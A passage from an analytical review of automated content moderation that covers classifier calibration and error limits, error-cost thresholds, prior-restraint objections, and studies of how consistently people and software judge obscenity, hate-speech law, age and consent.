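If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of lawful and unlawful items, a score of 0.9 corrects to a probability of about 0.0009 on a platform where one item in 10,000 is unlawful. An item would need a score of about 0.99997 to have a corrected probability of 0.8. The correction assumes that only the proportion of unlawful items has changed, and that they still look like the unlawful items in the training set. Uploaders who alter their images to get past the filter break that assumption.

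### The limit set by hidden facts

Suppose 100 intimate images look alike to a classifier, and the people shown in 30 of them never agreed to publication. The best score the classifier can give each image is 0.3, the probability that the person shown did not agree. A threshold below 0.3 flags all 100 images, including 70 that the platform should have left up, while a threshold above 0.3 flags none and misses the 30. No threshold can separate the two groups, and more training images would only make the estimate of 0.3 more precise.

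The general limit is

lowest possible error rate = E[min(*p*, 1 − *p*)]

No classifier can have an error rate below E[min(*p*, 1 − *p*)], where *p* is an item's true probability of belonging to the category, given everything the classifier can see, and E is the average over all items. Statisticians call this limit the Bayes error. The lowest possible chance of error is 0.3 for an item with *p* = 0.3, but only 0.01 for an item with *p* = 0.99. If a false negative costs *C*_FN and a false positive costs *C*_FP, the lowest possible average cost is E[min(*p* × *C*_FN, (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP)].

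The minimum error depends on the classifier's inputs, so adding an input can lower it. Suppose the platform lets people report images of themselves, and it receives reports for 24 of the 30 non-consensual images and, by mistake or malice, for 2 of the other 70. The chance that an image is non-consensual is then 92% if it has been reported and 8% if it hasn't. Flagging only the reported images produces 8 errors, compared with at least 30 for a classifier that uses only the image. This reduction in errors is the statistical case for the complaint procedures in the Take It Down Act.

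Llansó, van Hoboken and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Content Moderation, and Freedom of Expression*, note that using inputs such as who is speaking, or how the sender and receiver of a message know each other, would significantly reduce privacy. A classifier that reads people's private messages to learn whether they consented might therefore be a bad idea even if it made fewer errors.

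*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that estimates of the limit can be too low or too high when *p* is taken to be the share of an item's annotators who say yes. With few annotators per item, the estimate is too low on average. If three annotators each have a 30% chance of saying yes, they will often be unanimous by chance, and the estimated limit averages 21% when the real one is 30%. As annotators are added, this error shrinks most slowly for borderline items, where *p* is near 0.5.

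The estimated limit can also be too high. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small pictures, which its creators found by searching the internet for words such as animal names and then shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. For a later version, CIFAR-10H, about 50 people labelled each picture after seeing only the shrunken version. Ushio and colleagues treated those votes as probabilities in a two-class version of the task and got a limit above the 0.05% error rate of an existing model. No model can beat the true limit, so the estimate must have been too high. The labellers were unsure about blurry pictures whose original labels came from a better source.

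Hidden facts can also cause the opposite error, making the estimated limit too low. Every annotator took the 17-year-olds for adults, so the estimated limit for those images is zero, even though nobody can tell the person's age from them.

### Two meanings of 0.6

For a hidden fact, such as whether an intimate image is non-consensual, a calibrated score of 0.6 means a 60% chance that the fact holds. Of 100 images with that score, about 60 are non-consensual and 40 are not. When the classifier instead applies a vague standard to a joke, the same score means that six in ten qualified judges would say the joke meets the standard, so every joke with that score would divide the judges in about the same way.

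The cost formula fits the images more easily than the jokes. If the platform removes all 100 images, it wrongs about 40 people, and *C*_FP is the harm to each. With the jokes, nobody can identify which 40 the platform should have left up. The expression for irreducible error, E[min(*p*, 1 − *p*)], also changes meaning under a vague standard. It becomes the average share of the panel in the minority, which is a measure of disagreement.

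To apply the formula to a vague standard, a developer has to decide what counts as a mistake. Suppose again that false positives are four times as bad as false negatives, so the threshold is 0.8. If a mistake is a decision that a randomly chosen judge would reject, there is a 60% chance that the judge would find the joke unlawful, which is below the threshold, so the platform should leave it up. If a mistake is a departure from the majority view, the joke is unlawful because most judges would say so, and the platform should remove it however much worse false positives are.

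The first reading suits a platform that expects a single judge to rule on the case. The second is closer to the parts of the *Miller* test that refer to a community's standards. Neither suits the question of whether a work has serious value. The Supreme Court held in *Pope* that most people may be wrong about that.

Some scores reflect both uncertainty about a hidden fact and disagreement about how to apply a vague standard, and more evidence can resolve only the uncertainty about the fact. If there is an 80% chance that a speaker meant to stir up hatred, and 75% of judges would call the speech incitement if he did (and none if he didn't), the score is 0.6. The platform could learn more about the speaker's intent from his other posts, but those posts would not resolve the disagreement among judges.

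### Who sets the costs

Elkan's formula requires someone to choose the error costs first. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for rare categories, treats the need to know these costs as a drawback of the whole approach. For speech, they are hard to set partly because no one knows what a deleted joke is worth. People also disagree about who has the right to set them, and about whether a platform may trade one person's lawful speech for another person's safety at all.

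The legal scholar Douek (2021) argues in *Governing Online Speech* that such trade-offs are unavoidable. Her opening example is Facebook's ban on adverts for medical face masks in March 2020. The company's automated system blocked volunteers who were trying to organise people to sew masks for hospitals, while scammers' adverts still got through. A platform that enforces any rule at Facebook's scale will make both kinds of error. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on more than 105 million items, not counting spam and fake accounts. If one in a thousand of those actions had been a mistake, Facebook would have made more than 1,100 mistakes a day.

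Douek concludes that platforms should openly choose which errors to prefer and publish how often they occur. She calls this thinking in terms of probability and says it is not foreign to law. No legal system guarantees accurate decisions, and courts distribute the risk of error through burdens of proof and limits on resources. American free speech law also distributes this risk, but it accepts many false negatives to avoid false positives. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely described this as a refusal to tolerate false positives. In the formula, this means a very large *C*_FP and a threshold close to 1.

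Her other principle is proportionality, which requires a stronger justification for a greater restriction on speech. Platforms can attach a warning to a post or show it to fewer people instead of deleting it. A mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken deletion, which is a reason to apply warnings at lower scores. But a warning also prevents less harm, so *C*_FN falls as well. The threshold for a warning is lower than the threshold for deletion only if the damage from a mistake falls proportionally more than the harm prevented.

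Critics of balancing reply that free expression and safety cannot be measured in a common unit. Justice Scalia compared the exercise to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Douek thinks this objection is overstated, because judges who claim only to sort speech into categories also weigh interests, but less openly. She is more troubled that platforms do the weighing, because they have no public mandate to balance rights, no special skill at it, and a business stake in the result.

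Left to itself, a platform applying the formula will tend to count the costs it bears, such as fines, lost advertisers and departing users. A speaker who loses a lawful post bears most of that loss personally, so the threshold that minimises the platform's costs may be far from the one that minimises total costs. Publishing the threshold and evidence of calibration would at least let outsiders work out the cost ratio the company is using. Douek argues persuasively that we need to choose between errors, but leaves the choice to a process that hardly exists yet.

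### The objection to filtering before publication

Some critics object to filters regardless of where the threshold is set. A prior restraint stops speech before publication, or before a court has finally ruled on it, rather than imposing a penalty afterwards. Llansó and colleagues argue that a system which automatically judges posts and keeps them from appearing fits this definition exactly. They acknowledge that people broadly accept such screening for malware, spam and child abuse material, but warn against extending it to other kinds of speech. They also see a tension between engineering evaluations, which measure a filter's overall performance, and human rights law, which usually concerns whether the filter treated a particular person properly.

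Vargas Penagos (2025), in *The digital prior restraint*, sets out why lawyers have traditionally thought prior restraint worse than later punishment:

- The speaker has to take the initiative, by seeking permission or asking someone to lift the restriction.
- Publication is delayed, which can destroy the value of news.
- The decision is abstract, because the censor has to guess at consequences that have not yet occurred.

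An upload filter makes millions of decisions without any hearing. By contrast, three U.S. Supreme Court justices complained in 1971 that less than a week was too little time to decide whether the government could stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

Part of this objection fits into the cost formula. Delay and the burden of appealing make a false positive worse at upload than after publication, which is a reason to set a higher threshold for upload filters. These filters also decide before anyone has replied to a post or complained about it, so they lack inputs that could lower the irreducible error. But correctly blocking a post before publication prevents more harm than removing it afterward, especially for images that others will copy within minutes.

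No value of *C*_FP can express the rest of the objection, because if it is wrong to make people pass an automatic check before they speak, a more accurate check is still wrong. Douek concedes that most automated moderation happens at upload and therefore operates as a prior restraint. She replies that the legal tradition on prior restraint concerns governments and does not settle how to treat a private company's restrictions. This reply is weaker when a law compels the company to filter. Llansó and colleagues accordingly oppose mandatory filters more firmly than voluntary ones, which they prefer if platforms add safeguards for users' rights.

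Legal systems disagree about how much weight to give the objection. American courts almost never allow prior restraints by the government, and the American Convention on Human Rights prohibits prior censorship. The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, held in *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991) that prior restraints are permissible but need "the most careful scrutiny". In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey*, it ruled against a temporary block on all of Google Sites that was imposed because of one allegedly unlawful page. Yet in *Sanchez v. France* (2023), it described some automatic filtering, or moderation after publication, as desirable for catching clearly unlawful comments quickly. The EU judgments on copyright and defamation filters take a similar position. European law therefore allows filters, but in response to the objection it limits which posts they may block and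 requires safeguards.

### Capping one kind of error

People who cannot agree on how bad each kind of mistake is may still agree on a limit for one of them. The Neyman-Pearson approach caps one error rate and minimizes the other. A regulator might let a filter flag at most 0.1% of lawful posts and require it to catch as many unlawful ones as it can within that limit. Nobody has to state *C*_FP or *C*_FN, and users know in advance how often the filter may flag lawful posts. That would answer part of Graham Smith's complaint that Ofcom's criteria are unpredictable.

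Suppose a developer wants to cap the share of lawful posts that score above the threshold at 0.1%, and sets the threshold so that exactly 10 of a sample of 10,000 lawful posts score above it. The rate among all lawful posts will still exceed 0.1% about 58% of the time, because the sample may contain unusually few high-scoring posts. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) identifies this as a common mistake and gives a method that leaves a safety margin. For 95% confidence of meeting the cap, the method would allow only 4 of the 10,000 posts to score above the threshold, which reduces the risk of exceeding the cap to about 3%. With fewer than about 3,000 lawful posts, no threshold chosen from the sample can give 95% confidence.

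A cap on the false positive rate still holds when prevalence changes, as long as lawful posts keep looking the same. But because the cap doesn't depend on prevalence, it doesn't guarantee any level of precision. The classifier in the top row of the earlier table meets a cap of 0.1%, yet 92% of the items it flags are lawful. Setting a cap also involves a moral choice, since choosing 0.1% over 0.01% means accepting ten times as many wrongly flagged posts to catch more unlawful ones. The resulting threshold implies a ratio of error costs, as any threshold does.

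Capping one error rate can also leave the other very high. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) point out that when the two classes overlap heavily, even someone who knew the true distributions might be unable to decide every case and keep both error rates under their limits. They propose leaving as few cases undecided as possible while capping both error rates among the rest. The undecided cases form a review band, which is set by the error limits and does not require specifying error costs.

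They tested the idea on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, with an error limit of 25%. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, a standard Neyman-Pearson classifier typically kept the first error rate under the limit, but the second was well above it. When indecisions were allowed, both rates were typically below 25%.

The guarantee covers only the cases that the classifier decides. If the classifier flags a random fraction of the 100 indistinguishable images, it flags the same fraction of the consensual ones and misses the rest of the non-consensual ones. The two error rates therefore add up to 100%, so it can keep both under 25% only by deciding none of these images. All 100 then go to reviewers, who may have no more information than the classifier had.

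### What theory cannot supply

Who counts as a qualified judge is a legal or political decision that cannot be settled mathematically. If a panel of lawyers gives a joke a score of 0.4 and a panel drawn from the group it mocks gives it 0.8, both scores can be perfectly calibrated, each to its own panel.

Theory also cannot show how much a dispute over error costs matters in practice. Someone who thinks a false positive is 4 times as bad as a false negative and someone who thinks it is 19 times as bad disagree only about items that score between 0.80 and 0.95. If 50 posts in a million fall in that range, a human can review them all and the two don't need to settle the dispute. If 50,000 do, the dispute affects what people can say on the platform. How many posts fall in the range depends on what people post and, for a vague standard, on how much judges differ.

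A count of false positives leaves out some of the harm a filter causes, because the filter only scores what people post. A person who expects it to misread a joke may decide not to post the joke.

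## Studies of whether people agree on what a legal standard covers

A vague standard causes more trouble for a filter when people differ more in how they apply it. Researchers have measured these differences for obscenity by surveying the public, because the *Miller* test makes local opinion part of the law. For incitement to hatred, they have compared the labels that several annotators gave the same posts.

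### Community opinion on obscenity

In *United States v. Ellwest Stereo Theaters of Memphis* (1990), the federal government alleged that three videos of explicit sex between consenting adults were obscene. The company paid for a study to show the jury what local adults thought of the videos. *Discrepancies between the Legal Code and Community Standards for Sex and Violence*, by Linz, Donnerstein and colleagues, reports the results. One co-author was a lawyer for the defence.

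The researchers telephoned random numbers in the five counties that supplied the jurors. Of the 496 adults who completed the interview, 123 came in for a viewing. The researchers randomly assigned what each person watched. One of the three videos was shown to 75 people, clips of violence against women from R-rated films to 25, and an ordinary film to 23. They answered questions before and after viewing. In a separate telephone survey, 478 residents answered some of the same questions after hearing only a description of the material.

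| Share answering yes | Telephone survey | Before viewing | After viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex videos: acceptable to you for adults to obtain and view | 57% | 81% | 77% |
| Sex videos: tolerated in your community | 62% | 79% | 73% |
| Sex videos: appeal to a shameful or morbid interest of your own | 17% | 11% | 19% |
| Violent clips: acceptable to you for adults to obtain and view | 53% | 79% | 58% |
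| Violent clips: tolerated in your community | 74% | 83% | 87% |

About three quarters of the viewers accepted the videos that the government was prosecuting. Support for the violent clips fell sharply after people saw them, but obscenity law covers only sexual material and so could not be applied to those clips. Linz and colleagues concluded that the law did not match local opinion on either kind of material.

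But the viewers were not typical residents. Only 25% called themselves very religious, compared with 40% in the telephone survey, and they were more tolerant of sexual material before they saw any. The researchers estimated how the result would have changed if the people who refused to watch any film had taken part. Acceptance of the videos would have been between 62% and 78% if the refusers' opinions were close to the viewers', but anywhere from 40% to 100% if they could be very different. A majority probably accepted the videos, but the study can't rule out the opposite. The telephone survey's sample was more representative, but its respondents had not seen the videos, and a federal court had excluded a telephone survey from an earlier obscenity trial partly for that reason.

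People may also be poor judges of what their neighbours think. After watching the violent clips, 58% accepted them personally, but 87% believed the community tolerated them. Some of the gap may come from the questionnaire's wording, which used "acceptable" for the viewer's own opinion and "tolerated" for other people's. In an earlier study in Charlotte, North Carolina, the same group found the opposite gap, with residents accepting sex films themselves but thinking that others would not. The researchers blamed two years of well-publicised arrests and an obscenity trial, which could have persuaded people that their community was stricter than it was. If they are right, prosecutors can change what jurors believe the community standard is. An annotator whose instructions mention "community standards" has the same difficulty as a juror, so the label may record either the annotator's own opinion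 or a guess about other people's.

Viewers' reports of their own shameful interests are a weak measure of prurient appeal under the *Miller* test. Linz and colleagues asked viewers to imagine the same video with rape and bondage, and then with actors under 18. On a scale from 1 (acceptable) to 8 (not acceptable), the average rating rose from 3.6 for the original video to 5.4 for the first change and 7.0 for the second. Yet viewers were about as likely as before to deny that the video would appeal to a shameful interest of their own. People may be unwilling to admit to such an interest, whatever the material.

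Whether a community agrees also depends on the threshold for consensus. Fix (2016), in *A Universal Standard for Obscenity?*, set it at 75%. By that threshold, the Memphis viewers agreed that adults should be able to obtain the videos (77%) but not that the sex shown in them was acceptable (73%). Fix surveyed students at a university in the southeastern United States and concluded that the *Miller* test would be hard to apply. The test assumes that a community shares a view or that jurors can work out a single standard from its mixed views, and that jurors will follow this standard even when they disagree with it. Fix also found that earlier surveys had worded their questions too differently to support general conclusions.

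Courts have also considered how much standards vary between places. Barbara Nitke, a photographer who published pictures of unconventional sex between adults on her website, challenged the federal ban on online obscenity with a campaign group, the National Coalition for Sexual Freedom. They argued that because anyone in the country can open a website, publishers would have to censor themselves to suit the strictest communities. In *Nitke v. Gonzales* (2005), a federal court in New York required them to show that a substantial amount of material without serious value would be obscene in some communities and lawful in others. It ruled that they had not produced enough evidence, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2006.

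Nitke had the burden of proof and failed to meet it, but the judges did not find that standards were the same everywhere. The case therefore leaves open whether one national threshold could match local opinion across the country.

### Agreement among lawyers and law students

The hate speech studies measure agreement more directly. For *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2022), Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues asked German prosecutors who specialised in cybercrime to judge 156 posts under section 130 of the German criminal code, which implements an EU law against incitement to hatred. Volunteers invented the posts because the prosecutors would have had to investigate any real post they found punishable. The prosecutors relied on their own training and agreed closely with each other.

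*Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) found much less agreement. Three volunteers with training in criminal law, criminology and European law judged whether each of 100 English tweets could be prosecuted under the laws of Greece, Italy and the UK. An existing dataset had labelled all of the tweets as hateful towards immigrants or women.

| Law | Mean kappa | All three said yes | Two said yes | One said yes | None said yes |
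|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.19 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Italy | 0.42 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 |
| UK | 0.43 | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 |

The same experts judged the same tweets in every row, so the lower agreement in the Greek row must come from the law or from how well the experts understood it. The contrast with the German prosecutors is harder to interpret because prosecutors apply one country's law every day, while these experts were reading three countries' laws in English translation. Volunteers wrote the German posts as deliberate attempts at incitement, which may also have made them easier to judge. The experts needed about three hours to study the laws and seven to judge the tweets, which helps explain why samples in this field are small.

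Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023), in *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, used eleven definitions of hate speech from Canada's Criminal Code, Canadian human rights codes and the policies of five social media platforms. Ten law students labelled 488 posts. At least three students voted on each post, and the majority decided its label. Under these labels, 22 posts (4.5%) violated at least one definition and 28 were unclear. Majority labels don't show split votes, but the researchers later found 80 posts that had not been labelled as violations even though at least one student had voted "violates" or "unclear". That is nearly four times the number of violations.

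The students also understood hate speech differently from the people who labelled earlier datasets. Of 20 posts from a collection of implicit hate speech, nine were originally labelled hateful, but the law students found no violations. One post asked why anyone would lend money to a person "who can be deported at will". Luo and colleagues classed it as discrimination, which they distinguish from hate speech in the legal sense. In 20 posts from another dataset, the students found ten violations, while the original labels implied eight. A filter trained on ordinary hate speech labels is therefore likely to detect a different category from the legal one.

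In Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues' *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany*, two advanced law students labelled 800 random posts and 800 moderator-deleted posts from a medium-sized German platform, without knowing what the platform had decided. They checked the posts against a long list of German offences and typical platform rules. For criminal offences, they judged whether a conviction would be more likely than an acquittal. The students agreed on 97% of the random posts and 92.5% of the deleted ones.

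Those figures are not comparable with the much lower kappas in the other studies. Wagner and colleagues mention kappa, but the figures appear to be plain percentages, since they correspond to exactly 776 and 740 posts out of 800. Only seven of the random posts were illegal, so most of the agreement on the random posts could be chance. The students agreed on the legal ground for only one of those seven, an attack on Islam that they both classed as revilement of a religion.

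### Agreement among lay people, with and without instructions

Zufall and colleagues also tested whether lay people could do the prosecutors' job. One group received the text of section 130 and decided for themselves which of the invented posts were punishable. Their agreement was very low. Another group followed a decision tree that split the offence into simpler questions:

1. Does the post refer to a group of people, or to someone as a member of a group?
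2. Can the group be identified by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin?
3. Does the post incite hatred or violence against it?

A post was punishable only if it passed every step of the tree. "Muslims" would pass the second step, but "refugees" would not, because the EU law does not cover such a general group. People who used the tree agreed more with each other and with the prosecutors.

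The researchers then paid two lay people to label 1,000 posts with a manual based on a version of the tree for EU law. A qualified lawyer labelled 101 of the posts in the same way. These are the kappas:

| Label | Two lay people | First lay person and lawyer | Second lay person and lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets a protected group | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Incites violence | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
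| Incites hatred | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Incites either | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Punishable | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Zufall and colleagues summarise their results by saying that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation. In their figures, agreement was by far the lowest on one element, incitement to hatred. The manual used German case law to define this as conduct that is meant to create or strengthen an emotional hostility towards the group and is capable of doing so. The "punishable" label follows automatically from the answers about group and incitement, so a difference over either is enough to change it. Kappa for that label also tends to be low when few posts are punishable (about 4% here). Splitting an offence into elements makes the vague part easier to find, but annotators still have to judge it.

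Trained lay people agreed with the lawyer about as much as with each other. Their kappas on the "punishable" label were also close to those Korre and colleagues got from legal experts for Italian and UK law. The posts and laws in the two studies differ too much to rank the groups, but a law degree evidently does not guarantee high agreement.

Wagner and colleagues studied a platform with both paid and volunteer moderators. Of 800 deleted posts, the moderators gave a legal reason for removing 29 and the researchers judged 31 illegal, but only three posts were in both groups. The moderators and researchers agreed on 93% of the posts, because most were in neither group, but kappa was only about 0.06. The low kappa overstates their disagreement about the law, since a moderator who removed an illegal post for breaking the site's own rules may have known that it was illegal too. Of 800 random posts,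 the researchers judged seven illegal, and the moderators had left five of those online.

The teams that studied hate speech law also scored language models against their labels, but the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Why annotators disagree

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) divide disagreement about safety labels into three kinds, each with its own remedy. They wrote about companies' policies for AI output, but the scheme also fits legal standards.

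| Cause | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Operational failure | Annotators misunderstand the task or make slips | Better training and checks |
| Policy ambiguity | The text can bear more than one reading | Clearer text |
| Value pluralism | Annotators hold different views about what is harmful | A decision about whose view counts |

Annotators make mistakes even when a task requires almost no judgment. In Korre, Muti and colleagues' *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024), three annotators marked which terms, such as "race" or "abuse", appeared in 493 definitions of hate speech from laws, dictionaries and other sources. Their average kappa was 0.64, mostly because one of them overlooked a term. A kappa of 0.6 on a legal standard may therefore reflect many simple mistakes.

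The German platform's moderators probably made such mistakes as well. The researchers found no violation of the law or the platform's rules in 21 of the 29 posts that the moderators deleted for legal reasons. Some of the posts gave advice on buying shoes or a computer. Wagner and colleagues recommend more legal training and more time per post, which should help with difficult cases. But moderators don't need legal training to recognize that advice about shoes is lawful, and reviewing a sample of deletions would have caught these mistakes.

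One of the tweets judged under Greek, Italian and UK law read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two of the experts thought it did not necessarily show a racial motive. The third considered the political climate and the planned wall on the Mexican border, and thought the tweet could be prosecuted. Korre and colleagues say the guidelines should have made clear whether to use such background. This is policy ambiguity, and one added sentence could remove it. Annotators would still have to decide whether demanding mass deportation amounts to inciting hatred, and people with different politics may disagree about that however clear the instructions are.

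Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and pluralism are often hard to separate, because whoever clarifies a policy has to choose between values. A company can rewrite its own policy but not a statute, so clearer instructions may improve agreement while moving the labels away from the law. The law may also have settled whose view counts, which in obscenity cases is the local community's or a reasonable person's, depending on the prong of the test. A majority vote among available annotators represents neither, and it doesn't distinguish between mistakes, different readings and different values.

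A developer could ask annotators why they disagree, but people often cannot say accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's rules from the labels. Their software checks each text for 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and then fits a simple model that predicts when that annotator will call a text unsafe. The models matched the labels of AI annotators more than 80% of the time. Comparing two people's models can show which concepts they weigh differently, but someone still has to work out whether they read the instructions differently or hold different values. The three causes also leave out disagreement over hidden facts, such as a speaker's intent, which more evidence could resolve.

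### What high and low agreement can show

High agreement shows that annotators apply a test consistently, but it may be the wrong test. The EU law lets member states add a condition to the offence, for example that the speech must disturb public order. Zufall and colleagues left these optional conditions out of their decision tree because few states use them. In a state that does, annotators could follow the tree perfectly and agree on every post, yet still mark some posts as punishable when a court would acquit the people who wrote them.

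Both law students called the same seven posts on the German platform illegal, but they agreed on the legal ground for only one. A criminal court can convict only if it finds every element of a particular offence, so agreement on the label "illegal" can hide a disagreement that would matter at trial.

Zufall and colleagues' annotators marked only 6% of 80 hateful posts that had appeared in court decisions as punishable. This does not show that they were wrong about the rest, because some of the cases may have concerned other offences, such as insult, or ended in acquittal. A direct check would compare labels with verdicts on the same posts for the same offence.

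A standard can have clear cases even when overall agreement is low. Kappa summarises agreement across a whole set of items, and the 100 tweets in the three-country study were all hateful, which excluded the ordinary posts that nobody would think of prosecuting. Even so, all three experts considered eight of the tweets open to prosecution under UK law. If they had said yes at random, at the same overall rate, they would all have said yes to about one. Under Greek law, they all said yes to four, compared with about two expected by chance, which is weak evidence of clear cases. Because Korre and colleagues counted the votes on each tweet, a developer could use the tweets with unanimous votes as test cases and send the others to a lawyer.

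## Studies of judging age, consent and intent from content

The lawyers and students in the last section could read everything they needed and still disagreed about how the law applied. When people judge a hidden fact such as age, researchers who know the true date of birth can measure error as well as disagreement. Researchers rarely have such a record for intent or consent, so studies of these mostly measure whether readers interpret the same content the same way.

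### People's judgements of age

Cattaneo and colleagues (2009) tested whether forensic pathologists, paediatricians and gynaecologists could tell if sexually mature females in pornographic images were under 18. They did badly, and no better than lay people. Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues (2017), in *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*, note that the study covered only older adolescents. Medical training probably helped so little because doctors judge age from signs of physical development. Children reach each stage of development at very different ages, and someone who is sexually mature has passed through them all.

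Kloess and colleagues studied the full range of ages, using files from one British case that had ended in a conviction. One of their five coders had spent more than eight years in a national police unit for child sexual abuse. The other four worked for a police force but did not classify such images in their current jobs. Each coder worked alone, without a time limit, and decided whether each image was an indecent image of a child. Each pair of coders had between 1,212 and 2,233 images in common.

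Kappa for the ten pairs of coders ranged from 0.39 to 0.73. Three pairs reached 0.61, the researchers' cut-off for acceptable agreement, and a fourth had 0.60. Raw agreement was between 87% and 95%, but only because both coders judged most of the images not to be unlawful. When at least one coder in a pair thought an image unlawful, both did in 30% to 60% of cases. Of the images that all five coders saw and at least one marked as unlawful, they were unanimous on 39 and split on 73.

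The researchers then discussed 20 of the unanimous images and 36 of the disputed ones with the four police employees. Prepubescent children appeared in 17 of the 20 unanimous images but in only nine of the disputed ones. At least 22 of the disputed images belonged to the least serious legal category, "erotic posing", where people can also disagree about whether an image is indecent. The child's age and the vague standard of indecency were therefore often both hard to judge in the same image, and a single yes-or-no label does not show which one the coders disagreed about.

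The coders found young children easy to recognise from their faces, their teeth and their size next to an adult. For teenagers, they had to rely on make-up, clothing, the furniture in the room and even the file name. Whoever makes an image controls most of these cues, and the coders thought some children had been dressed to look older and others younger. A classifier trained on such labels may learn to use these cues as well as faces.

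One coder felt that leaving out borderline images would do the children a disservice, and thought she might have decided differently on another day. Police officers in earlier research, by contrast, said they concentrated on images that clearly show guilt. If investigators set borderline images aside, their files will contain few confirmed examples of 16- and 17-year-olds, and a classifier trained on those files will perform worst at those ages.

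*Diagnostic Features for Human Categorisation of Adult and Child Faces* (Faghel-Soubeyrand, Kloess and colleagues, 2021) examined which parts of a face people use to tell children from adults. Sixteen people, nine of them police forensic analysts, each judged fragments of 12 faces over 2,400 trials. The eyes and jawline helped them recognise children, while the eyebrows and the bridge of the nose helped them recognise adults. Software adjusted how much of the face was visible to keep each person's accuracy at about 75%, so that figure doesn't show how accurately people normally make this judgement. The results could help train analysts to look at the face instead of the props.

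X-rays carry more information about age than photographs do, but people disagree about them too. Franceschetti, Merelli and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of interrater reliability in age assessment of minors*, gave 36 raters ten dental and ten hand X-rays of people aged 8 to 19. For teeth, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.34 among medical students to 0.54 among forensic physicians. For hands, it ranged from 0.07 among dental specialists to 0.72 among anthropologists. No group reached 0.8, the lowest value the researchers considered satisfactory. Raters with some experience of age assessment agreed far more than untrained ones on hands (0.70 against 0.32), but hardly more on teeth (0.37 against 0.34). Expertise can therefore help raters agree when there is a standard method and the evidence bears on age. However, the study compared raters with each other and with two specialists, and did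 not check their assessments against dates of birth.

Software can also estimate age from these X-rays. *A two-stage deep learning approach for forensic age and sex determination* describes a model with an average error of about eight months for people aged 15 to 19. The paper recommends reporting a probability, such as a 90% chance that someone is over 18, instead of a verdict of "adult" or "child". A filter could use a calibrated probability directly, but platforms do not have X-rays of the people in uploaded images.

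### Automated estimates from faces

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that estimates age from a face. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested such software on about eleven million photographs of people whose ages were recorded, taken from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. In the August 2025 update, the average error for 18- to 24-year-olds in immigration office photographs ranged from 2.2 years for the best software to 5.9 years for the worst.

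NIST also tests a policy called Challenge 25, which some shops use when they sell alcohol. Anyone who looks 25 or older can buy it, and anyone who looks younger has to prove their age. For each of five of the programs, the table gives the share of young people wrongly judged to be 25 or older from immigration office photographs. Each share is an average over both sexes and six regions of birth.

| Software | Average error at ages 18–24 | 14-year-olds | 17-year-olds | 20-year-olds |
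|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.2 years | 0.1% | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| Innovatrics (version 001) | 2.3 years | 0.7% | 4.8% | 16.8% |
| Idemia (version 002) | 2.6 years | 0.1% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| ROC (version 001) | 3.2 years | 0.4% | 6.8% | 27.7% |
| Neurotechnology (version 001) | 3.2 years | 5.8% | 16.9% | 30.2% |

Hanaoka and colleagues warn against using average error to assess age checks, because it does not show how many estimates are far too high. ROC and Neurotechnology have the same average error, but Neurotechnology passes more than twice as many 17-year-olds. Idemia has a larger average error than Regula but passes fewer 17-year-olds. Some developers also submitted programs that judge only whether someone is above an age limit, and these did no better than comparing an estimated age with the limit.

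NIST tests whether people are old enough, so it counts judging a 17-year-old to be 25 as a false positive. The same mistake is a false negative for a filter that detects images of minors.

The best software has improved since testing began. In May 2024, error rates in the Challenge 25 test ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, as Biometric Update reported at the time. In May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Most of that improvement had happened by August 2025, when Idemia's rate for 17-year-olds was 1.9%.

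These averages hide large differences between groups. The Innovatrics program in the table classified 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa as 25 or older, but only 2% of boys born there and 2% of girls born in Eastern Europe. An older Dermalog program did so for 31% of the Eastern European girls and 13% of the East African girls. Most programs overestimate girls' ages more often than boys'. The group with the most errors varies by program, so a platform that wanted to correct for these differences would need separate measurements for its own software. Biometric Update reports that the gaps are shrinking in the newest software.

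Filters will probably be less accurate than these figures suggest. The programs generally made larger errors on webcam photographs taken at the border than on posed office photographs, and NIST did not test the effects of cosmetics or disguises. An uploaded sexual image may be badly lit, or show the face from the side or not at all.

### Why a small average error leaves many mistakes near 18

Suppose a program's errors follow a bell curve centred on the person's true age. If the average error is *m* years, the standard deviation is about 1.25*m*, and the chance that the program estimates a person of age *a* to be 18 or older is

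1 − Φ((18 − *a*) / 1.25*m*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The table shows the results for two hypothetical programs.

| True age | Average error of 2 years | Average error of 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 16 | 21% | 6% |
| 17 | 34% | 21% |
| 17½ | 42% | 34% |

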